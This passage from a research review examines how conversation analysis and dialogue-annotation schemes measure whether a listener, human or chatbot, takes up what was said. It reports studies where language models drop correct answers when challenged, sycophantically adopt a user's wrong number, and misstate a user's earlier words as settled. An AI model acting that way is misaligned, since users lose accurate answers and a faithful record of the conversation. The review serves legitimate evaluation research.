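Zinken and Küttner sorted the interpretations into six types, including challenges, clarifications and summaries. They independently coded the same 20 cases and reached a kappa of 0.66. A weighted kappa, which treats disagreements between neighbouring types as less serious, was 0.84. The test was small and the two coders had developed the types themselves, but the gap between the figures suggests that the boundaries between neighbouring types are blurred.

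Therapists from different schools also slant their summaries differently. Elina Weiste and Anssi Peräkylä, as described by Knol and colleagues, compared formulations in psychoanalysis and cognitive therapy. Both kinds of therapist highlighted parts of the client's description or rephrased it. Psychoanalysts also connected the client's experience to other times and places, while cognitive therapists sometimes exaggerated what the client had said until it sounded implausible. Kurhila and Radice note that these exaggerations seem designed to make the client disagree. A coder therefore can't treat every denial as a sign that the summary failed, because the therapist may have wanted the client to protest that things aren't that bad.

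In their own comparison, Knol and colleagues found that CBT therapists reworded the patient's talk in 86 of 100 excerpts and repeated it in 11. Psychodynamic therapists, whose approach descends from psychoanalysis, reworded it in 61 of 100 and repeated it in 34. Each group of 100 came from only four courses of therapy, so individual therapists' habits could account for some of the gap. Psychodynamic therapists still reworded more often than they repeated, even though their treatment manual advises them to hold back from interpreting.

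### Formulations by chatbots

Conversation analysts seem to have published little, if anything, on the formulations that chatbots produce. Saul Albert, a conversation analyst at Loughborough University, has written widely on conversational technology. His university's list of his work, *Publications for Saul Albert*, includes items up to 2026 on smart speakers, a test of "artificial sociality" and a review of conversation-analytic studies of AI, but no title about chatbots' formulations. One researcher's list is weak evidence about a whole field, though it would probably show some sign of a substantial body of work on the subject.

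The closest evidence comes from research on chatbots as therapists. Scholich et al. (2025) found that chatbots offered validation and reassurance, as good therapists do, but gave too much directive advice without asking enough questions and relied on generic interventions. The study did not examine the chatbots' summaries separately. Still, its findings suggest that the confirmation slot deserves attention, since a chatbot that moves quickly to advice gives the user little chance to correct its version of the problem first.

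In one of Antaki and colleagues' extracts, a client explains that his illness began when a barmaid was "horrible" to him, and says something unclear about pressure. The therapist begins with a loud "so", as if to sum up, then breaks off and says that she is a bit confused. Antaki and colleagues infer that she did not yet have enough information to offer even a tentative version of what he meant. Because she could abandon a summary she could not support, the summaries she completed are better evidence that she had followed him. A language model can produce a fluent summary of an equally muddled account, so its summaries would be equally good evidence only if it also refrained from summing up when it had too little information.

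## What does repair show about whether a contribution was taken up?

When a listener misunderstands a speaker, the speaker can correct the misunderstanding, and a listener who takes up the correction has to respond differently from before. Such corrections are one kind of repair, and they help measure uptake because an observer can compare the listener's responses before and after the correction.

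### The parts of a repair

A repair has three parts: the trouble source, which is the talk that someone treats as a problem; the initiation, which signals the problem; and the completion, which deals with it. The trouble source need not be a mistake. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks quote a speaker who begins to say that the bell rang, breaks off, and says "the doorbell rang" instead. Repairs can fail. In another of their examples, Roger asks Ken for an opinion, Ken eventually says "Hm?", and Roger answers, "Forget it."

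The person who starts a repair isn't always the one who completes it, so there are four types:

| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example from Schegloff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | Someone mentions people who have gone "this year", then says "I mean this quarter" |
| The listener | The speaker | Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan replies "Well he was" |
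| The speaker | The listener | Someone can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" |
| The listener | The listener | One person says a group was "playing around", and the other changes this to "fooling around" |

Conversation analysts call the person whose talk contains the trouble "self" and anyone else "other". Roger's "He is?" therefore starts an other-initiated self-repair. In an unpublished manuscript from about 1971, Sacks and Schegloff reported that repair starts most often in the turn that contains the trouble, less often in the next turn, and least often in the turn after that.

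In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted how often listeners start repair in informal talk among family and friends. Their recordings cover 12 languages on five continents, including Lao, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The count excludes cases where speakers fix their own words unprompted or correct a listener's misreading.

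Listeners in every language studied started repair in the same three ways. They could signal trouble without locating it ("Huh?"), ask about one part ("Who?"), or offer a version to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific form they could, which leaves the speaker less to do. Almost half of the turns that started repair (48.3%) repeated some or all of the turn that caused the trouble. Repetition shows the speaker which part needs fixing.

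### Correcting a misreading

Third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the other person's response has revealed, is the most useful kind of repair for studying uptake. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) gives an example from a civil defence headquarters. Annie, the press officer, asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. Zebrach says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing. Annie says she means the roads, not the shelters. Zebrach says "Oh!", pauses for eight seconds, checks that she wants to know about the closed ones, and begins a list with "Broadway".

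Annie's question is in first position, Zebrach's answer in second and Annie's correction in third. Such corrections often begin with "no", reject the listener's reading and then supply the intended one. Any of these parts can be missing, as Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Third position repair*. Schegloff's main observation is that the correction gives the listener another chance to respond to the original turn. The listener usually responds differently the second time.

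The new answer shows that Zebrach took up the correction. It names a road and reuses the word "closed", which was in Annie's question but not in her correction, so Zebrach evidently combined the correction with the question. If Zebrach had said only "Oh, you mean the roads", the restatement would have been accurate, but Annie would still have had nothing to tell the press.

A correction tests uptake better than a smooth reply does, because a smooth reply might have fitted even if the listener hadn't taken up what was said. After a correction, the old response is known to be wrong, and the listener can't replace it just by rewording the correction. The listener also has to change the right part and leave the rest alone. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024), a study of models that handle both images and text, describes repair as almost always requiring highly specific revisions to what the model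 has already built.

Suppose the student with the forgotten proofs gets reply C, "So tonight, close the book and write one out," and answers, "No, I mean doing the exercises." The reply "So it's the exercises you want to do" would only restate the correction. "Then try one exercise tonight with the book closed" would take it up, because it changes the task from writing out a proof to doing an exercise and keeps the rest of the plan.

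Listeners sometimes realize they have misunderstood without being corrected. In another of Schegloff's examples, Marty asks Loes, who looks after the office supplies, whether she has a calendar. She reaches for the one on her desk. When he asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one." She had thought he wanted to look up a date, and his second question led her to reinterpret the first. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair, and he had found only a handful of cases. Her repair is particularly good evidence of uptake because she worked out her mistake herself.

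### Restating a correction and acting on it

*No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) turned third-position repair into a test for language models. The test starts from ambiguous questions, such as one asking for the name of the princess in *Frozen*. Crowd workers saw the answer to one reading of the question (Elsa) and wrote a correction that would get the answer to the other reading ("no I mean the name of the younger sister"). This produced 3,305 short dialogues, each with two alternative corrections.

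The researchers then put each question to GPT-3 Davinci, an OpenAI model, both as the dialogue ending in the correction and as a single unambiguous question that included the correction. A model that had taken up the correction should give the same answer both times, even if the answer is factually wrong. After they set aside the questions that Davinci couldn't answer in the unambiguous form, its two answers matched exactly in only 11.7% of cases. With ten example dialogues in the prompt, the figure rose to 31.9%.

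Davinci did much better at rewriting the original question to include the correction. Two of the researchers rated these rewrites, also produced with ten examples in the prompt, at an average of 4.56 out of 5 for avoiding the misunderstanding and 4.27 for asking for the same information as the reference question. The model could usually restate what the user wanted, but it gave the matching answer less than a third of the time.

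These figures probably exaggerate the gap between restating a correction and acting on it. "Ministry of Information" didn't count as an exact match for "British Ministry of Information", and a model can answer the same question differently for reasons unrelated to the correction. Asking each unambiguous question twice would have shown how often this happened. The results are also dated, since GPT-3 was already an old model in 2023. But the method would work on any model, and it directly measures whether the answer depends on the correction.

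Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that when a chatbot recovers from a misunderstanding, the human has done the repairing. They told ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The chatbot replied as if the violin had broken. They then tried several versions of the next message. When they wrote that they hadn't meant the violin and that the bottle broke, the chatbot apologised and correctly said that the violin had fallen on the bottle and broken it. When they wrote instead that "the other thing" broke and left pieces of glass, it apologised and said that a bottle had been dropped, which contradicts the first message.

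Pütz and Esposito noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to reuse the wording of the correction. They conclude that it did not reconsider the first message and that its successes were accidental. A few constructed exchanges are too little evidence for this. One failure shows that the model was sensitive to wording, but the successful reply combined the correction with the earlier detail about dropping the violin.

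The claim that the human does the repairing also needs care, because in third-position repair the original speaker always supplies the correction, as Annie did for Zebrach. Whether the contribution was taken up depends on what the listener then does with the correction. Reused wording is still a useful warning to coders, because if a reply contains only words from the correction, the listener may not have gone back to the original message. It therefore helps to look for something from that message that the correction left out, such as Zebrach's "closed".

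In one version, the user only mentioned being left with small pieces of glass and didn't correct the chatbot. The chatbot switched to the bottle and gave safety advice without mentioning its earlier mistake. Pütz and Esposito rightly treat this as inconsistent with its first reply, but the advice did depend on what the user had just said. Loes's "Oh, you want one" also showed Marty that she now understood his first question differently, and it let him confirm the new reading.

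In their last example, Pütz and Esposito challenged a chatbot's answer without giving it any new information. They asked whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but the chatbot said no, citing 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number. When they asked "Are you sure?", it changed its answer to yes. When they asked whether it was sure now, it changed back and gave the same irrelevant multiplication. If they had stopped after the first challenge, the exchange would have looked like a successful repair.

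### Keeping wrong answers and abandoning right ones

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested the same kind of challenge on five models, using 2,511 maths problems with an answer and 2,600 without one. One of the unanswerable problems puts "-6 crayons" in each of 16 rows and asks how many crayons there are. Claude multiplied the numbers and answered −96, when it should have said that the problem can't be answered as stated.

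After each answer, the researchers continued the conversation in three separate ways, whether or not the answer was right:

- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that … is correct?", with the model's own answer filled in
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The number was always 36, chosen because it was not the correct answer to any of the problems. The three challenges become more specific, much as "Huh?", "Who?" and "She had a boy?" do.

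Lachenmaier and colleagues call these challenges third-position repair initiations, but a user who asks "Are you sure?" is doubting the model's answer, not explaining their own question as Annie did. By Schegloff's definitions, this is closer to a listener starting repair on the previous turn. Unlike Annie's correction, the challenge gives the model no new reading of the problem, so taking it up would mean checking the answer again.

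On the answerable problems, the models responded to the challenges very differently:

| Model | Right at first | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70b) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | At most 62.1% |

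Across the three challenges, GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers, but GPT-4o also kept about 72% of its wrong ones and Phi-4 kept 75% to 82%. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned many right ones. When asked "Are you sure?", it abandoned 43.4% of its right answers, roughly 1,000 problems, and corrected only about 80 or 90 wrong ones, so a user who challenged every answer would have lost more than ten right answers for each one gained.

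Mistral's response depended more on the wording. It kept 92.2% of its right answers when the challenge named the answer, but only about 63% when the user asked "Are you sure?" or suggested 36. When its first answer was wrong, suggesting 36 led it to a new wrong answer 78.9% of the time.

The exact figures for DeepSeek and Mistral are uncertain. The shares of right answers they kept imply that their accuracy after the challenges should average at least 59% for DeepSeek and 62% for Mistral, but the paper's appendix gives 37% and 40%. Either way, both models abandoned many right answers. The correction rates for the other models are based on few cases, because those models made few mistakes. Claude got only about 50 answerable problems wrong, so its 11.8% correction rate represents about six problems.

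All five models did much worse on the unanswerable problems, getting between 18% (DeepSeek) and 45% (Phi-4) right at first. Some of the wrong answers included a remark that something was wrong with the problem. A rough automatic classifier (75% accurate) found such remarks in about 70% of Claude's wrong answers and 42% of Phi-4's. Here too, the model acknowledged the flaw but gave a number anyway.

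Challenges helped some models here. DeepSeek changed about half of its wrong answers to right ones, and Claude corrected between 34% and 46% when the challenge did not suggest a number. But when the user suggested 36, Claude's correction rate fell to 13%. It answered 36 to 1,127 of the unanswerable problems, about 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 when the user suggested it. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion is also sycophancy, but it matters here because Claude took the suggestion without trying to check the problem.

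A model can therefore fail at uptake either by giving way or by holding firm. If it always does one or the other, its response doesn't depend on whether its answer was right. Counting every changed answer as uptake would reward DeepSeek for abandoning right answers, and counting every unchanged answer as a failure would penalise GPT-4o for keeping them. A more informative measure compares how often a model changes wrong answers with how often it changes right ones.

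GPT-4o changed fewer than 1% of its right answers but more than a quarter of its wrong ones, though it usually replaced the wrong ones with other wrong answers. By this comparison, its resistance to changing an answer depended on whether the answer was right. It may have rechecked the sum, or it may have been less confident in the answers it got wrong.

These results describe models from 2024 and 2025, some of which already had successors when the study appeared, so the rates may not hold for current models. Later work suggests that the general difficulty remains. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites studies in which models committed early to a wrong reading and struggled to recover, or did worse when users revised what they wanted over several turns. It also reports that models can often correct an error once they know where it is. Naming the final answer didn't have this effect on GPT-4o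 or Phi-4, perhaps because it doesn't show which step in the calculation went wrong.

### Misstatements that prompt no repair

All these tests depend on someone objecting. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a failure that the user may see no reason to object to. A "trace" is any part of the conversation that someone may refer back to. In a trace mutation, the model misstates what was said, or who said it, as if its version were already agreed on.

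Bensen gives one example of each from his own work with language models. In a frustrating coding session, he wrote that in future "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that today he needed to escape a loop. The model answered "Got it", approved the decision and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen reads this as turning his commitment into something to avoid. In the other, he asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology of a document he and the model had drafted together. The model replied, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section."

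Zebrach's misreading was easy to notice because pointing at shelters didn't answer a question about roads. The model's error was harder to notice because its plan did deal with what Bensen wanted that day, and its reply began by agreeing with him. If the user overlooks the changed clause, later work may proceed as though nobody had planned to unify the code. The error can also carry over into a new session if the user starts it from a summary of the old one. Bensen accepts that a user who notices the error can still correct the model, but the user then has to reopen something the model presented as settled.

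Bensen also showed the coding exchange to models from ten families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini Pro, in 40 scripted sessions. No model identified the reversal without help. This is weak evidence that models can't detect such errors, because Bensen used a single exchange, judged all the responses himself and changed some of the prompts partway through. The exchange also has a milder reading, in which the model's reply meant only that today's plan shouldn't put anything off. Many of the tested models gave this reading, which may be correct.

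The change from "we" to "you" is clearer, but Bensen didn't test other models on it. The two examples show that a misstatement can enter a conversation without prompting a repair, but they don't show how often this happens. To find such cases, a coder has to compare each restatement with the original message instead of relying on the user to object.

### Exchanges without repair

Most exchanges contain no repair, and people sometimes leave a misunderstanding uncorrected even when they notice it. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Ann tells her sister Betty that her husband, Bud, is out riding a bike. Betty infers that he didn't go golfing. Ann takes this as a remark about herself and says that she can't go boating for a long time. Betty responds with a sympathetic "Awww", then asks whether Bud wasn't playing golf, as if raising it for the first time. An automatic search for phrases like "no,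 I mean" would miss this misunderstanding. Schegloff notes that a speaker who doesn't correct a misreading can seem to have endorsed it.

People may leave more misunderstandings uncorrected when they talk to a machine. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, which found that people start repair less often when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. A chatbot user can also rewrite the prompt, start a new conversation or leave, and the original transcript will then contain no correction. Written conversation between people has a related problem. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes.

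Suppose a model misreads 10 messages in 100, and users correct two of the misreadings. Of the 98 exchanges without a correction, eight still contain a misreading, so their error rate is about 8%, only slightly lower than the overall 10%. Researchers can supply the corrections themselves instead of relying on users, as Balaraman and colleagues did, but this measures how a model responds to a correction, not how many misreadings users leave uncorrected.

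## How do general dialogue annotation schemes code a listener's response?

Conversation analysts usually study a small number of exchanges closely. Researchers who want to count what listeners do across thousands of exchanges need labels that different coders will apply in the same way, and many use a dialogue-act scheme. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, such as asking, answering or acknowledging. Coders divide the talk into short units, often about a clause long, and choose labels for each unit from a fixed list. *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2* (Bunt, 2017) advises coders to put themselves in the addressee's place and ask what the speaker is trying to achieve. For instance, "Do you know what time it is?" is usually a request to be told the time.

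These schemes weren't designed to measure uptake. We can test whether their labels can do so anyway by applying them to the replies to the student who keeps forgetting proofs. Reply B rewords the student's message ("It sounds like you revise nightly but the proofs don't stick because you only read them"), and reply C acts on it ("So tonight, close the book and write one out"). A scheme that could measure uptake would label B and C differently because of how each takes up what the student said.

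### DAMSL

*Draft of DAMSL* (Allen and Core, 1997) describes Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers, a scheme for dialogues in which two people solve a problem together. Coders can give one utterance several labels, because the same words can answer a question, show understanding and make a promise. Forward functions, such as requests, describe how an utterance affects what comes next. Agreement and understanding are among the backward functions, which relate the utterance to earlier talk.

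A response that shows understanding can get one of three labels: Acknowledge for "uh-huh" or "okay", Completion for finishing the speaker's sentence, and Repeat-rephrase for repeating or paraphrasing what the speaker said. B would be labeled Repeat-rephrase, and so would a word-for-word echo of the student's message.

C would be an Action-directive, which is a forward function. Allen and Core give an almost identical example, in which one person says "I need to get the train to Corning" and the other replies "Go via Bath." They label the reply as a directive and give it no backward function, since nobody asked a question. If the first person had asked how to get to Corning, "Go via Bath" would have counted as an answer. They also tell coders not to mark understanding that a reply merely implies. DAMSL coders would therefore separate B from C, but C's label would not show that C depends on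 what the student said.

DAMSL usefully distinguishes two kinds of question. A listener told to take the train to Dansville might ask "Dansville, New York?" to check what the speaker meant, which DAMSL labels Signal-non-understanding. A listener who asks "to get the oranges?" has understood the instruction and wants to know the reason for it. Allen and Core label this question Hold because it leaves the proposal open.

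Core and Allen, in *Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme*, tested the scheme on eight dialogues about moving goods by train, totalling 604 utterances. Three undergraduates and a graduate student coded the dialogues, with two or three coders for each. Kappa was 0.76 for answers, 0.57 for understanding and 0.42 for agreement. By the convention Core and Allen cite, even tentative conclusions need a kappa above 0.67.

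The main difficulty was coding "okay". When one speaker says "so we'll take the train through Corning" and the other says "okay", the second speaker may be accepting the plan or just waiting to hear the rest. Core and Allen say that in many such cases a coder would have to read the speaker's mind to tell which. As one remedy, they suggest counting "okay" as acceptance unless the plan is later rejected or questioned. This is similar to how conversation analysts judge a turn by what follows it.

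### Switchboard's tag for summaries

Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca (1997), in *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation*, adapted DAMSL for Switchboard, a large collection of telephone conversations. Eight linguistics graduate students labelled 1,155 conversations, about 205,000 utterances, in four months. They worked from transcripts and spent about half an hour on each five-minute call. The annotation was meant to improve speech recognition, so some tags depend on an utterance's wording as well as its function.

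The Switchboard team split DAMSL's Repeat-rephrase in two, with one tag for a repeated phrase and another for a summary or reformulation. Both are very rare. These are the counts for the main tags that concern understanding, out of 197,489 utterances:

| Tag | Example | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Uh-huh" | 37,096 | 19% |
| Summary or reformulation | "Oh, you mean you switched schools for the kids" | 919 | 0.5% |
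| Collaborative completion | "Who aren't contributing" | 699 | 0.4% |
| Repeated phrase | "Oh, fajitas" | 660 | 0.3% |
| Signalled non-understanding | "Excuse me?" | 288 | 0.1% |

The summary tag would fit B but not C, which would get the tag for commands and proposals. But the summary tag covers both bare paraphrases and summaries that draw a conclusion. In one call, a speaker says that a nursing home needs people trained for a certain type of problem, and the listener adds, "Who know what they're doing with that," which says almost nothing new. Jurafsky and colleagues give the same tag to "so it's fairly safe", which sounds like an inference. The version of C that the student could correct, "So you never write them from memory?", might get either this tag or the one for questions phrased as statements.

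Some replies that show clear uptake get neither the summary tag nor any other tag for understanding. In one example, a parent says she doesn't feel comfortable leaving her kids in a big day care centre because there are so many children there. The listener asks, "Worried that they're not going to get enough attention?" The parent says yes, and adds that she also worries about colds. The listener has suggested a reason the parent hadn't given, and the parent builds on it. Jurafsky and colleagues tag the listener's turn as an ordinary yes-no question because of its form, the same tag they give "Do you have to have any special training?"

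In another call, a speaker asks how old the other person is and hears "I'm twenty-eight." The speaker says "Twenty-eight", which is tagged as a repeated phrase, then gives their own age, 23. A moment later the same speaker says, "So there's maybe a five year gap between us." The speaker has used the answer to work out the gap, but this remark is tagged as a plain statement, the most common tag in the corpus. A researcher who counted the tags for understanding would therefore include the repetition but leave out the remark about the gap.

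Collaborative completion, in which a listener adds to the speaker's sentence, comes closer to uptake. When one speaker says "you'd have to murder more than one other person" and the listener adds "Besides him", the addition makes sense only as part of the first speaker's sentence, and the first speaker can reject it. But completions depend on hearing a sentence before it is finished, and a chat model gets the whole message at once.

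Jurafsky and colleagues also code how the first speaker receives a summary. They treat the summary as an unspoken question about whether it is acceptable, so they code a "yeah" that follows as an acceptance rather than just an acknowledgement. Researchers can then count how often speakers reject summaries, which is more informative than how often they accept them.

The average kappa between pairs of labellers was 0.80, but this is a poor measure of agreement on the summary tag. If two labellers each used the tag for 0.5% of utterances but never for the same ones, they would disagree on only 1% of all utterances, and kappa would be only about 0.01 lower than if they had agreed on every summary. Jurafsky and colleagues report that much of the disagreement was over whether a statement was an opinion. They also had to drop DAMSL's distinction between new and repeated claims because they couldn't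 tell the two apart in casual talk. This suggests that restatement would be hard to code across a long conversation, though comparing one reply with one message should be easier.

### Feedback in the ISO standard

ISO 24617-2 is an international standard for labelling dialogue acts. The current edition is ISO (2020), and Bunt's guidelines explain the earlier 2012 edition. The standard is closely related to another scheme, DIT++. According to *DIT++ Taxonomy of Dialogue Acts, Annotation Scheme, and DiAML*, DIT++ adds act types from DAMSL and other schemes to an earlier taxonomy for information dialogues.

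ISO coders put each act in one of nine dimensions, two of which concern feedback. Auto-feedback is about the speaker's own processing of what came before, as in "What?", and allo-feedback is about the other person's. "No, Tuesday", said to correct a mishearing, is allo-feedback, and the reply "Ah, I thought you said Thursday" is auto-feedback. A student who answered B with "well, I do copy them out sometimes" would be giving allo-feedback, so the standard can code the corrections that make B useful.

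Bunt treats both repetition and paraphrase as auto-feedback, but like Clark and Schaefer he distinguishes showing what one heard from showing how one understood it. When a customer asks to travel "next Saturday, in the afternoon", an agent who offers a flight "On Saturday May 8 after 12 p.m." shows how they understood the date, so the customer can object if it is wrong. The standard's feedback labels record only whether processing succeeded or failed, so this agent would get the same label as one who repeated the customer's words.

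DIT++ has finer labels, dividing feedback into five levels: attention, perception, interpretation, evaluation and execution. An exact echo of the student's message would show success at perception, and B would show success at interpretation. C wouldn't count as feedback at either level, because its label would be an instruction or a suggestion about the task.

C implies that the listener understood the student and accepted the diagnosis, which would place it at evaluation or higher. But Bunt tells coders to leave out implied feedback, because nearly every sensible reply implies some and marking it all would be impractical. Even a repeated phrase can go unmarked. In one of the standard's worked cases, from *Annotated Examples*, an answer to a question about Munich begins with "For Munich". The phrase gets no feedback label because the answer would sound awkward without it. The levels could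 therefore separate B from C only if researchers also coded the feedback that the guidelines leave out.

The standard also links each feedback act to the utterance or stretch of talk it concerns, which would connect B to the student's message. This link probably wouldn't show that B left out "instead of doing them", since those words belong to the same unit as the rest of the diagnosis. For C, a coder could add an optional link showing that the diagnosis is the reason for the instruction. This would record C's dependence on the message better than C's label does.

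Fang, Cao and colleagues converted the Switchboard tags to ISO labels in *The Annotation of the Switchboard Corpus with the New ISO Standard*. The summary tag was not among the six they had to sort by hand, so it probably went straight into positive auto-feedback, which ended up with 46,382 utterances, most of them presumably "uh-huh" and "yeah". If so, the conversion erased even the distinction between summarising and acknowledging. Only 17 utterances were labelled as positive allo-feedback, and none as negative allo-feedback. Fang and colleagues explain that a missing label means only that no Switchboard tag matched it, so the conversations may contain many more cases.

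Three postgraduates sorted the six difficult tags, with an average agreement of 0.69. This figure is an adjusted kappa, which assumes the same chance agreement however often coders use each label, and it can be much higher than Cohen's. For the two coders who had 82% agreement but a Cohen's kappa of zero, the adjusted version gives 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. The 0.69 doesn't measure agreement on feedback, because none of the six tags was for summarising or repeating.

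### A recent label that merges more

*Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice agents, examines what speakers do when a listener talks over them. The speaker may continue as if nothing had happened, yield the floor, or adapt. "Adapt" is a broad label that applies whether the speaker acknowledges the listener, rewords something or revises what they were saying, as long as they keep the turn.

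Lu and colleagues took recorded conversations and had PersonaPlex, a voice model that listens while it speaks, take over the speaker's side for ten seconds, starting just before the listener interjected. In 66 usable cases, the listener offered something like a missing word, a correction or a clarifying question. The recorded speakers adapted in 45 of them (68%) and PersonaPlex in 23 (35%).

In one of their examples, a listener comments on a task. The recorded speaker acknowledges the comment briefly and goes back to a story about calling a friend for help. PersonaPlex acknowledges the listener's phrase, says that it doesn't have the parts it needs, and proposes a trip to the store for them. Both responses count as "adapted", though the model's response uses the comment and the person's hardly does. The gap between 68% and 35% therefore reflects how often comments got any response, and the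 gap in uptake could be larger or smaller.

The 68% may also be too high, because the reviewers who decided which contributions were collaborative could see how the recorded speaker responded. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, assigned the response labels, and a human reviewer checked 150 of them. The reviewer agreed with 85% of the model's "yielded" labels and 77% of its "continued" labels, but only 69% (35 of 51) of its "adapted" labels. Lu and colleagues suggest that further scoring could separate acknowledgement from successful incorporation.

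### Grounding acts and the label "use"

Traum's scheme labels each utterance by what it does for grounding. *Conversational Grounding* (Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two sets of dialogues. In Meetup (5,131 annotated utterances), two people type messages while moving through a grid of rooms and try to end up in the same room. In Spot the Difference (4,934 annotated utterances), two people talk over an audio link to find out how their pictures differ.

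Traum defines seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement and cancel. Together they build a grounding unit, the stretch of talk in which one piece of information becomes shared. For example, one person initiates a unit by saying "And I see one stone only". The other requests a repair by asking "Only one?" The first makes the repair with "yes one big stone", and "Okay yeah" acknowledges it and closes the unit.

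Mohapatra and colleagues divided Traum's single label for acknowledgement into four, with a grade for how firmly each one grounds the information:

| Kind of acknowledgement | What the listener does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat back | Repeats the information | High |
| Explicit acknowledgement | Says "okay" or similar | Medium |
| Use | Uses the information to provide further details | Medium |
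| Move on | Changes topic when no response was needed | Low |

B would most likely be coded as a "repeat back". C would be coded as a "use", and its instruction would also start a new unit. This comes closest to distinguishing restating what someone said from building on it, and coders would make the distinction for the right reason. Coders also applied the "use" label to connect units about the same topic, which gives a rough record of what later talk depended on.

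The grades put the two replies in the opposite order, with B high and C no better than "okay". This resembles Clark and Schaefer's list, where word-for-word repetition is the strongest evidence. Jokinen and Traum (2026) still teach a similar scale in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, on which repeating something back establishes agreement on content, while an acknowledgement only signals agreement. The order makes sense when two people must get a room or a picture exactly right. But the grade measures how securely the information got across, so a study that used it to score uptake would reward paraphrase.

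"Use" is also a broad label. It covers "Oh I love Paris!!" in reply to someone who is going there next month, and a bare "yes" in reply to "Is there a bed?" The boundary between "use" and "move on" is unclear. In one Meetup dialogue, a player reports being at a staircase with no plant, and the partner asks, "hmm shall I come and look for you?" The annotators coded this as "move on", although the offer seems to respond to the player's location.

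People rarely repeated information back when typing. The annotators found 10 repeat backs and 1,273 uses in Meetup, compared with 153 repeat backs and 542 uses in Spot the Difference. The tasks differ, but typed words also stay on the screen, so people have less reason to confirm them. A chat model that restates every message before answering would be doing something the Meetup players hardly ever did.

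Kappa between the two annotators, calculated over all the acts together, was 0.81 for Meetup and 0.78 for Spot the Difference. Meetup had only 10 repeat backs, so the annotators could have disagreed about every one without visibly changing its kappa. Mohapatra and colleagues do break down the results by act for T5, an older language model that they trained to assign the labels. At best, T5 got 74% of the uses right in Meetup and 1% in Spot the Difference, and it never identified a repeat back. They held out 15% of the data for testing, so the Meetup test can have contained only one or two repeat backs.

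Applied to all five replies, the schemes would probably give these labels:

| Reply | DAMSL | Switchboard | ISO | Mohapatra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I see, that makes sense" | Acknowledge | Acknowledgement, appreciation | Positive auto-feedback | Explicit acknowledgement |
| B. Restates the message | Repeat-rephrase | Summary or reformulation | Positive auto-feedback | Repeat back |
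| C. "Close the book and write one out" | Action-directive | Action-directive | Instruct or suggestion | Use, initiate |
| D. "Which step goes first?" | Info-request | Wh-question | Set question | Use, initiate |
| E. Ten revision tips | Action-directive | Action-directive | Instruct or suggestion | Use or move on, initiate |

Every scheme in the table separates B from C. But DAMSL, Switchboard and ISO give C the same label as E, the generic list of tips. Their labels record what kind of act a reply performs, so an instruction gets the same label whether or not it draws on the message. Coders using Mohapatra and colleagues' labels would at least have to ask whether the tips use what the student said, though they might disagree about whether sharing the topic of revision is enough.

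### Labelling beliefs

Other researchers label what the speakers believe as the conversation goes on. *Conversational Grounding in LLMs* (Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with coding acts. One of its examples is *Finding Common Ground*, in which Markowska and colleagues (2023) annotated spoken conversations for common ground, meaning what the speakers believe and take each other to believe. They extracted propositions from the dialogue and tracked the status of each one from each speaker's point of view.

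The propositions in the student's message would be that the student revises every night, that the proofs don't stay in memory and, less certainly, that the cause is reading them instead of doing them. B would show that the listener had registered most of this. An attentive coder might also notice that B adds "only".

C would leave the beliefs in much the same state as B. The listener who gives this instruction evidently accepts the diagnosis, and the action C adds for the student may not appear in a list of beliefs. The scheme would therefore have trouble separating B from C. It could separate C from E, because nothing in E's ten generic tips suggests that the listener accepted or even noticed the diagnosis. Belief labels and act labels have complementary weaknesses here, so a coder who used both could tell all three replies apart.

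Elizabeth and colleagues point out that when programs do this work, mistakes in extracting events and beliefs carry over into the estimate of common ground. Evaluations also usually compare the result with only one possible course of the conversation and ignore whether a system can recover from a mistake. The listener in C never says that the diagnosis is right, so human coders face the more basic difficulty of inferring the listener's agreement from the instruction, much as Core and Allen's coders had to decide whether "okay" meant that the speaker accepted the plan.

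## How do classroom and counselling codes separate restating from building on?

Dialogue-act labels record whether a reply is an instruction or a question, but rarely whether it uses what the other person said. Teachers and counsellors learn to work with what students and clients tell them, so researchers in both fields have written codes to try to capture whether a reply does this.

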